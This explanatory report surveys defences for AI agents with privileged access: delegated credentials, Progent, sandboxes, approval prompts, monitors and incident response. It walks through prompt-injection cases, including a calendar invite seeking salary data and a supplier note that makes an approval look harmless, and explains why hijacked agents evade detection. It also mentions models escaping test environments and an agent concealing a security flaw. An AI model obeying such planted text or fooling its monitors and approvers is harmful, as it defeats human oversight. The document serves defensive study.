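Labels on data limit where information may go, but an operator also has to decide which systems an agent can use, on whose behalf and until when. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the access its current task requires. Engineers can work this out in advance for a payroll program, which does much the same thing every month, but an agent's tasks are more open-ended.

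*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. Nobody knows that the agent will have to read the user's recent mail and post a summary on Slack until the agent opens the email. An operator who wants such tasks to finish without interruption has to grant permissions in advance for every task the agent might encounter.

Operators also have little reason to take permissions away. An agent with too little access stops working and someone complains, while an agent with too much works normally. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company where Maiti is an executive. One agent's configuration file held 12 keys to outside services, and any program on another agent's machine could read all of that agent's credentials. LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked more than four months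 after staff had marked it for revocation.

A permission can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that handles customer support tickets checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the agent, still relying on the start-up check, calls account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

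### One request, from delegation to expiry

Surapani and colleagues discuss a request to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The main agent hands the job to a booking agent, which finds a seat for $847 and prepares to pay for it. Their requirements and the six agencies' recommendations together suggest a scheme with five steps:

1. The organisation gives each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys and lists it in a register. Services refuse any agent that isn't on the list. Proving its identity doesn't yet entitle the agent to spend anything.
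2. The user delegates authority for this task. A machine-readable grant names the user, the purpose, the destination, the date and a limit of $1,500. The main agent can pass some of this authority to the booking agent, but can't add to it.
3. When the booking agent is ready to pay, a separate service issues it a short-lived credential that works only for this purchase.
4. Before the charge goes through, software outside the model compares the amount, the destination and the owner of the card with the grant. It repeats the check for every call, so an earlier approval doesn't carry over.
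5. The credential expires once the agent has paid, or sooner if the user cancels. The log connects the charge to both agents and to the user.

An agent can instead work through the user's own login, which takes less effort to set up.

| | Own identity and a credential for the task | The user's full login |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Buy one flight to Tokyo for up to $1,500 | Anything the user can do |
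| A planted instruction tells it to buy something else | The check refuses the purchase | The payment service sees an ordinary customer |
| The user cancels the task | The credential stops working | The login keeps working until someone changes it |
| An investigator reads the log | The log names the agent and the user it acted for | The log names only the user |

The check in step 4 can block an attack without recognising it. In a second request traced by Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The user has given the agent permission only to read that week's calendar. When the agent tries to open the salary record and then to send an email, the software blocks both actions because the user hasn't granted permission for either.

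Where an organisation puts a check affects what the check can catch. The email service can verify the credential and identify an outside recipient, but it has no information about the task, so it must either allow the message or refuse all outside mail. Software that runs alongside the agent has that information, but it can't stop a call that reaches the email service by another path. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

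Existing products provide only parts of this scheme. Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform records which agent role made each call, but not the person it acted for. The July 2026 version of the MCP authorisation rules lets an agent start with narrow access and request more when a service refuses a call, but the agent's credentials don't describe its task. No common standard turns an instruction like "book the cheapest flight" into limits that a payment service can enforce. Most credentials also expire at a set time, which may be in the middle of the task or long after it ends.

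Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

### Permissions that grow only with approval

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, addresses tasks whose access needs become clear only as the agent works. It checks every tool call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "post to Slack, but only to this user", and blocks any call that no rule allows.

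A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text, and proposes changes as the task proceeds. Ordinary software then compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, then a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval.

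In the email example, the model requests permission to read recent mail and post on Slack, based on the list of jobs. This expands the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack account, the model limits posts to that account, and this restriction takes effect automatically. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and requests permission to send email, the software identifies the request as an expansion and holds it for approval.

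With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The first set of rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues had the simulated user approve every expansion, to represent someone careless. The results therefore show that the model usually wrote sensible rules, but they don't measure how much the approval step would add. Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

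Progent doesn't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Like CaMeL and FIDES, it depends on correct policies, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out.

### Sandboxes, allow lists and separate duties

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach on a computer, whatever credentials the agent holds. The usual sandbox is a container, which shares the computer's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a flaw in the kernel may let a hostile program escape. gVisor, which Maiti's company chose, puts a second, smaller kernel between the program and the computer's own. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker containers over ten years and one in gVisor, though fewer people use gVisor or search it for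 flaws. Maiti reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer.

A sandbox can stop an agent from erasing the computer's disk, but it can't check whether an email serves the user's task. A network allow list further restricts the agent by blocking connections to destinations the operator hasn't approved. Maiti's research agents could contact only their model provider, GitHub and a project tracker. Such lists need upkeep because services change their network addresses and developers ask for temporary exceptions. Data can also leave through an approved destination such as GitHub, which hosts strangers' projects as well as the company's own.

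Maiti also moved the credentials out of the agents' reach, into a small program next to each agent. The program adds them to outgoing requests, so a hijacked agent has no credentials to steal. The agent can still misuse the connection while it is running, so the program also limits the destination, size and frequency of requests.

Separation of duties means that no agent can complete a sensitive action alone. The six agencies suggest roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. In an accounts office, the Reader could open invoices but not pay them, and the Actuator could pay them but not read outside mail. The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents adds little protection if they share a model and read the same documents. The agencies also recommend preventing agents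 from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs.

### What an operating system can and can't stop

These limits work best when the agent has no good reason to cross them. But an agent that runs on its user's own computer often has to change the files that hold its memory, instructions and settings. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker has already hijacked such an agent and tests whether Linux can protect those files.

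The researchers tried six ways of altering or removing the agent's memory file. Making the file read-only stopped three, and also giving the administrator ownership of it stopped four. Three stricter mechanisms stopped all six, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved. Each rule depended only on the account, the file and the operation. A poisoned note and a useful one can be identical in all three, so a rule must either allow both or block both.

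Detection had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues ran several detectors on 55 attacks and 60 normal runs:

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches preset rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
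| Statistical baseline | Unusual size or timing of changes for that kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Patterns learned from earlier attacks and normal runs | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged every normal run in which the agent changed its own files, so it detected changes rather than attacks. The last two detectors raised fewer false alarms but could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. The false-alarm rates are also less precise than they look because the 60 normal runs were 20 scenarios repeated three times.

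Backups were more dependable. Copies stored under a separate account restored the files after all eight attacks tested, and they survived an attack that destroyed every backup the agent could reach, including those under its own account. Restoring an old copy still discards any legitimate changes made since then, and someone has to know which copy is clean.

Chen and colleagues suggest that changes to memory and instructions should be a separate step that a trusted program must approve. That program would need to know more than the operating system does, such as what task the agent is working on.

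### Designing for a hostile agent

Lu and colleagues propose ClawLess, a system designed on the assumption that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that someone will eventually lure them into doing so. It therefore doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. A monitor outside the agent checks each request the agent makes to the operating system against rules written by the operator.

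For every file or other resource e, ClawLess requires

P(e, downloaded script) ⊆ P(e, agent) ⊆ P(e, monitor),

where P is the set of permissions. A script that the agent downloads therefore runs in an inner sandbox and can never have more access than the agent. The agent can refer to a credential in order to use it, but can't read it.

Permissions can also depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a rule can bar an agent from sending anything over the network once it has read a sensitive file. Agents that never open such a file keep their network access. But if an agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the rule would need an exception for traffic to those servers, and the sensitive text could leave that way.

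ClawLess would also have trouble with the attacks that Chen and colleagues studied, because an agent with permission to add to its memory could add a poisoned note. An append-only rule, which ClawLess supports, would at least preserve the earlier notes. Lu and colleagues report no experiments, so it isn't clear how many attacks their system would stop or how much ordinary work it would block. They also assume that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws, though they acknowledge that no software or hardware is flawless.

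### Which actions should wait for a person?

Some decisions depend on what the user wants, so technical limits cannot settle them. The six agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Surapani and colleagues add payments, permission changes, messages to outsiders and software releases. They would let an agent do low-risk reading without approval, using a narrow credential and leaving a log entry.

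The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker who hijacked it could make it act without asking for approval.

Even a short list can produce many requests. An agent that answers customers' emails sends messages to outsiders all day, and a person who must approve each one may stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives 500, and argues that the second will approve a malicious request out of habit. It supports this with modelling, not tests on people.

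Reports from users fit that argument. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when tired or short of time. These accounts show that people stop checking, but not how often this lets an attack through.

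*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often offer an automated reviewer as the only alternative to repeated approval prompts, and users may have little control over it. A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts, because actions that stay inside it don't need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. The benefit depends on the sandbox being configured correctly.

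Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

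The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group asked to approve each action. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people approved more, but it is evidence that fatigue isn't the only problem.

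### What the approver sees

A person can read an approval request carefully and still approve a harmful action if the request leaves out important facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

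Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
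| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last arrangement did better than the plain log, but the difference could be due to chance. Unsafe requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers there may be less alert than these volunteers.

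The short descriptions only omitted facts, but a hijacked agent that writes its own summary can also misstate them, for example by describing the file as "invoice totals". The attacker then controls both the action and the evidence the person uses to judge it. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the facts from a separate program that records what the agent did. Their design also ties the approval to the exact action shown on the screen, so the agent can't change the recipient afterwards.

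Surapani and colleagues would also show the person which sources influenced the request and let them edit it or approve it once without setting a permanent rule. They think the best time to ask is after the software refuses an action. The person then decides whether to make a specific exception, and the action stays blocked if they do nothing.

The separate recorder can also stop actions without human involvement. In tests, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of one agent's unsafe actions that went ahead fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

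Even with the best of the four prompts, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If each decision were independent, an attacker who could make four such requests would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one approved. Some actions should therefore be impossible to approve from a prompt. Progent lets an organisation set permanent prohibitions that still apply when a user approves an expansion of the agent's permissions.

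## How can a covert compromise be noticed, contained and undone?

Permission limits and approval prompts let some harmful actions through, because an attacker can direct a hijacked agent to do things it is permitted to do. The operator then has to find those actions among the agent's ordinary work, stop the agent and repair the damage.

### Why a hijacked agent looks normal

Security teams often find intruders by looking for unusual activity, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. A hijacked agent can be harder to spot because it uses its own valid credential, its usual machine and its everyday tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection software tuned to normal behaviour may miss someone acting under a trusted agent's identity until a confirmed anomaly appears.

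An agent's normal behaviour also varies. The same prompt can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and the material around the prompt changes. Contacting a new website is suspicious for a payroll program but probably normal for a research agent.

Logs often record an action without the instruction behind it. The entry for a payment may show the agent, the amount and the recipient, but not the email the agent read an hour earlier that told it to pay. In another of the agencies' scenarios, several agents share payment approvals. Each keeps its own partial log, so when a payment goes wrong, nobody can easily tell which agent's decision caused it.

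Recording everything agents do creates a different problem, because the logs are huge and repetitive. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA wants federal agencies to plan logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack. A model's written reasoning belongs in the log, but it is incomplete evidence of why the model acted.

### Linking each action to its source

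Suppose an agent that pays invoices sends £4,800 to an unfamiliar bank account. The table compares an ordinary payment log with one that links each action to its request and sources.

| Question | Ordinary log | Linked record |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the payment? | The payment agent | The payment agent, for a named employee |
| What did the employee ask for? | No entry | "Pay this month's approved invoices" |
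| Where did the account number come from? | No entry | A note in the agent's memory |
| Where did the note come from? | No entry | An email attachment that the agent read three weeks earlier |
| What software was running? | No entry | The versions of the model, harness, skills and tool descriptions |

The harness builds such a record by giving every request an identifier and attaching it to each tool call that follows. It also gives each document an identifier, and it stores each note in memory with the identifiers of the documents it was based on.

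The record shows what the agent read, but not always which text influenced it. If the agent read 40 documents before making an odd payment, an investigator may have to examine all 40. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES can narrow the search because they track which source supplied each value.

The agent must not be able to alter these records. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The review requirement would have protected the firewall logs in their patching-agent scenario. A separate copy also helps against an intruder who takes over an administrator's account, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October before deleting records within minutes.

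A compromised harness could still write false entries, so investigators also need logs from the connected services, just as the operators at Natanz needed readings from outside the infected controllers.

Operators also have to keep the logs long enough. The SolarWinds operation went unnoticed for almost nine months, so an organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of how the attackers got in.

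### Baselines, decoys and separate monitors

A behavioural baseline describes what an agent usually does, including which tools it calls, how often and with which recipients. The agencies recommend raising an alert or pausing the agent when its behaviour departs from a baseline or breaks a fixed rule. They also suggest flagging differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did.

Baselines work best for agents with narrow jobs. If an attacker gained influence before the operator started measuring, the baseline will include the hostile behaviour as normal. A model update can also change how the agent works, so the operator has to measure again.

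A decoy credential is a fake key or password that no legitimate task needs. The operator stores it where an intruder would look and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours, so a decoy among them could have alerted its owner.

Decoys produce few false alarms, though an uncompromised agent that is struggling with a task may try any key it finds. They don't detect an attack that uses only the agent's real access, such as the £4,800 payment.

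Monitors should run under their own identity, on a machine the agent can't reach, and collect data directly from the connected services. The agencies recommend several independent monitors that check the agent's reports against system logs. Another language model shouldn't be the only monitor, since the text that misled the agent may mislead it too. A monitor can compare a payment's recipient with the approved supplier list without reading that text.

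Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because people can't review so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Security experts told CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best.

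### A million actions and ten attacks

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, 10 of them hostile, and a monitor catches 99% of the hostile actions but wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and about 10 true ones.

| | Actions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | about 10 |
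| Legitimate | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,010 |

The chance that a given alert is real is

(0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 999,990) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the whole set takes about 168 hours, roughly a month of one person's work. A reviewer who has just dismissed 99 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

These error rates are optimistic. Even the most selective detector that Chen and colleagues tested flagged 5% of normal runs. At that rate, a million actions would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

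Reviewers can start with the actions that could do serious harm. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are payments, permission changes or messages to outsiders, and all ten hostile actions are among them. A monitor with the same accuracy would raise about 30 alerts for these 20,000, a third of them real. One person could check those alerts in a day. Grouping alerts by task or source document also helps, because all ten hostile actions may come from one email.

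Automatic blocking would stop nearly all the hostile actions, along with about 1,000 legitimate ones. That may be acceptable if blocking only delays a payment until someone checks it. But if each alert shut down the agent and cancelled its credentials, the operator would have about 1,000 needless outages.

A stronger response, such as shutting down an agent, needs more evidence. If the operator shuts down an agent only when a second monitor with the same accuracy also raises an alert, about ten of the eleven resulting shutdowns would be justified. This assumes the monitors make unrelated mistakes, but an unusual legitimate job, such as a year-end payment run, might set off both.

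Waiting for a person is also risky. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of intrusions that another firm investigated, data theft began within 72 minutes. These figures come from conventional intrusions. An attacker who controls an agent may need even less time, because the agent already has access to several systems.

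The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance which containment steps will run automatically and who can act without waiting for approval. It also suggests asking what technical staff can change outside working hours. LiteLLM lost time in October because it had to wake the people who could remove its malicious Docker images.

### Responding to a compromise

The operator should suspend the agent from outside, because it may follow the attacker's instructions over a message telling it to stop. Suspending the agent also preserves its working memory, which deleting its container would destroy. The operator must also halt any scheduled jobs and other agents that the compromised agent started, since these may continue without it.

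Stopping an agent can interrupt important work. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends working out beforehand what the team can isolate without breaking the service, and what harm doing nothing would cause. For the payment agent, the plan might be for staff to pay urgent invoices by hand.

**Staff should revoke a compromised agent's credentials as well as stop the agent**, because an attacker may have copied them. Saul advises keeping a list of every identity that belongs to software, including service accounts, keys and delegated tokens. After revoking the credentials, staff should confirm that each service refuses them. Cline revoked the wrong token at first, and LiteLLM never revoked the key it had marked for revocation.

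To preserve the evidence, the operator should copy the agent's context, memory, instructions, scheduled jobs and skills, and record the version of every component. The operator should also copy the emails and web pages the agent read, because an attacker can change a page afterwards. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the operator should ask the provider to keep its records. Some of this evidence may disappear within minutes, so it helps if the system makes these copies automatically when it suspends an agent.

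Digests of the original files, stored where the agent couldn't reach them, will show whether anyone has altered the files. The security training organisation SANS asks in a readiness checklist whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. Without trustworthy digests or clean copies to compare the files against, a company can usually say only that it found no evidence.

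Investigators need to trace a compromise back to its source and forward to everything it affected. In the invoice example, they trace the payment back to the note in memory and then to the email attachment. They also look for every agent that read the attachment and every action based on the note. They might find two more payments, and a second agent that copied the false account number into the supplier database. Correcting the memory alone would leave that database entry in place.

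The agencies suggest Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for finding the causes of an incident across a whole system. In the invoice case, investigators using it would ask both who sent the attachment and why the payment service accepted a new account number without verifying it.

**Cleaning or restoring memory and configuration.** If the records are good, the operator can delete the false note and everything derived from it. Otherwise, it is safer to restore a backup from before the agent read the attachment and then re-enter legitimate changes from reliable sources. A backup from the day before the payment would still contain the note, which was three weeks old by then. The operator should also compare the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and skills with approved copies, and rebuild its software from verified versions.

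Before restarting a restored agent, the operator can give it the original task and attachment in a sandbox and check what it does. A good result is limited evidence that the agent is safe, because the model's output varies and the test may not include a hidden trigger. The agent should therefore restart with less access and closer monitoring. The operator can then expand its access and independence in stages, as the agencies advise for new deployments.

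### Why replacing the model may not be enough

Replacing the model may not remove the attacker's influence, even if the model appears to have made the bad decision. That influence may be stored outside the model, and a new model would read the same memory and use the same tools.

| What the attacker left behind | Would a new model remove it? | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| A false note in memory | No | Delete the note and anything derived from it |
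| A scheduled job | No | Delete the job |
| A malicious skill, package or MCP server | No | Remove it or install a verified version |
| A copied credential | No | Revoke it |
| A malicious adapter | Only if the adapter goes too | Replace the adapter and the settings that load it |
| A backdoor in the weights | Yes, if the new model doesn't share it | Choose a model with a separate origin, and check past decisions |

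A new model might ignore a false note that looks like an instruction, but it has less reason to question a supplier's account number in what appear to be the agent's own records.

Conversely, cleaning the memory does not remove a backdoor in the model. A newer version from the same developer may have the same backdoor if both versions were trained on the same poisoned data. Backdoor scans are too unreliable to determine whether a model has one, so an operator who can't find the cause may have to replace both the model and the stored data.

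### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with AI agents. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence", but its definition of an agent, a model with software that gives it tools, also covers the commercial agents companies use now.

The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and it covers uninstructed behaviour rather than agents that follow an attacker's instructions. It notes that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, and most of them are useful whatever caused the agent's behaviour. The last column below applies each practice to a covertly compromised agent.

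| Stage | Practice | Use after a covert compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Carries over, because limits on access hold whoever directs the agent |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Carries over if drills include a hijacked agent |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Carries over in part, because hostile actions may look routine |
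| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Carries over |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Carries over, with more attention to documents and suppliers |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Carries over, but the attacker may also hold copied credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Carries over, but the operator must also remove whatever the attacker left |
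| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Carries over, and should include others who use the same component |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Carries over, but as a cybersecurity incident |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Carries over, and can help others find the same attack |

Under the first practice, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, a fresh environment that the operator discards after each task. Discarding it removes anything an attacker left there, but not a note saved in the agent's long-term memory. The agencies also recommend mapping the places where an agent could leave something that outlasts its task, and sending all network traffic through a monitored gateway.

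Some of the advice is less useful against an attacker. Clear instructions about a task's limits may keep a well-behaved agent within them, but injected text can cause the model to ignore them. The warning about agents copying model weights matters to developers and companies that host their own models, but has little relevance for a customer who uses a model over the internet.

The second practice includes regular drills, criteria for scoring an incident's severity, and independent auditors. It also covers near-misses, which are events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. An injected payment that a rule blocks doesn't meet that definition, because an attacker directed it. Operators should record such cases anyway, since the attacker may try again. Johnson adds that the document calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause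 or restart a project, after staff have told them about the risks.

In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes the guidance more broadly than the document does. It urges all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices, and describes control incidents as significant actions "outside of the user's intent", which would include a hijacked agent's payment. An organisation that writes its own plan should state which definition it uses, or staff may disagree during an incident about which procedure applies.

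NIST is also working on guidance that covers attacks directly. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting where more than 400 participants considered attacks on AI systems as well as malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

### What affected third parties can expect

The organisation that runs an agent may not be the one harmed. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites.

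In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October guidance neglects such victims. According to the article's summary, the guidance leaves them "dangerously exposed".

Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and practice 2 includes creating channels through which third parties can report incidents and provide information. The definition of a control incident also includes harm to external systems as a factor in severity.

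The criticism applies more strongly to what a victim can demand. The practices are voluntary and written mainly for the organisation running the agent, so they give a victim no right to a prompt warning or to the agent's logs, which may be the only record of what the agent did and why. NIST's November announcement lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still needing clarification.

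In the meantime, potential victims can use the SANS checklist to check whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their own customers. The same plan would be useful if an attacker had hijacked the supplier's agent. In either case, the victim should ask the supplier when the agent took each action, which credentials it used and which files it opened or changed. The victim should also revoke any exposed credentials without waiting for the supplier to explain the cause.

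## Should agents be given privileged access now?

No permission scheme, monitor or recovery plan removes the risk of a hijacked agent, so an organisation still has to decide whether to give an agent privileged access at all. Government security agencies mostly advise against it for sensitive work. AI developers argue that organisations can manage the risk, and many organisations are already giving agents this access.

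### The six agencies' advice

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | Several agents share one key, and a thief can pose as any of them |
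| Design and configuration | The operator sets the system up insecurely | An outdated allow list lets an agent run commands it shouldn't |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways its designers didn't expect, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent conceals a security flaw instead of reporting it |
| Structure | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure | One agent's invented answer becomes another agent's input |
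| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | An agent starts sub-agents that the operator can't see |

A task that looks harmless by itself can be part of a structural failure. In the agencies' example, a small planning flaw leads several agents to keep handing unclear subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up answers, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which compromises a second agent and reaches sensitive data.

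The agencies also doubt that current tests can show whether an agent is secure. Results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which they say makes reliable validation nearly impossible. Until tests and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. For example, a company might do better to drop an unnecessary approval form than to have an agent fill it in.

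Requiring that any harm be reversible can rule out tasks that seem modest. An operator can restore a deleted calendar entry but can't take back a leaked salary list. An agent with read-only access to files may therefore be unsuitable if it has any way to send out what it reads.

The guidance advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks, but it recommends short-lived credentials and human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited in this way would never take. It also recommends expanding an agent's access in phases and reducing it after failures. The low-risk limit therefore makes most sense as a cautious default, and the other recommendations as precautions for organisations that give agents more access.

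In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published interim advice that also allows for riskier uses. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre wants organisations to first work out how much autonomy a system needs. For higher-risk deployments, it recommends robust sandboxes and warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model.

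### A weakness that may be permanent

In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gave a technical reason for caution in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Engineers fixed SQL injection, an old database weakness, by sending commands and data separately. Prompt injection may never have such a fix, because training, markers and classifiers are all attempts to add that separation to a technology that lacks it.

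David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. Designers should assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent can use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Suppose a recruiter's agent reads a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for an interview. Candidates can't approve their own interviews, so the agent can't either while it is working from the CV. It could still list the candidate's qualifications for a person to judge. The rule would allow privileged access for an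 agent that reads only its operator's instructions, but not for an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can open any internal file.

The history of SQL injection shows what could happen if developers ignore the problem. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

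Models have become more resistant to prompt injection since David C wrote, so fewer attacks succeed, but models still have no boundary between instructions and data. The NCSC argument is also about the model itself, and a system around the model can still offer guarantees. CaMeL and FIDES can stop a fooled model from breaking their rules, though they also prevent the agent from finishing some tasks.

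### The case for managed adoption

The Frontier Model Forum represents AI developers, who benefit when more organisations use agents. It accepts much of the agencies' account of the problem but puts more weight on what agents can do for their users. Its brief recommends several layers of controls, so that an attack doesn't succeed just because one control fails. The Forum also argues that strict rules alone may limit agents' usefulness too much, and suggests adding classifiers to make attacks less likely to succeed.

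The Forum and the agencies disagree mainly about who may take larger risks. The Forum says that more skilled and risk-tolerant users are better placed to use agents for sensitive or high-stakes work. The agencies' advice includes no such exception. Skill is a fair reason to make one, since an expert may configure an agent more safely, but risk tolerance is a weaker reason when other people bear the loss, as employees would if an agent leaked their payroll records.

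Tight limits also make agents less convenient. If an agent updates a calendar from the inbox every morning, revoking its access after each task means someone has to grant it again the next day. People may look for a way around the limits as a result.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, reports that people already share their passwords with agents. It concludes that for consumer services the secure option must also be the easy one. The same is probably true at work. If a company bans agents or takes weeks to approve them, some employees will let an agent use their login, which gives it more access than a managed account would. A ban therefore reduces the risk only if the company can enforce it.

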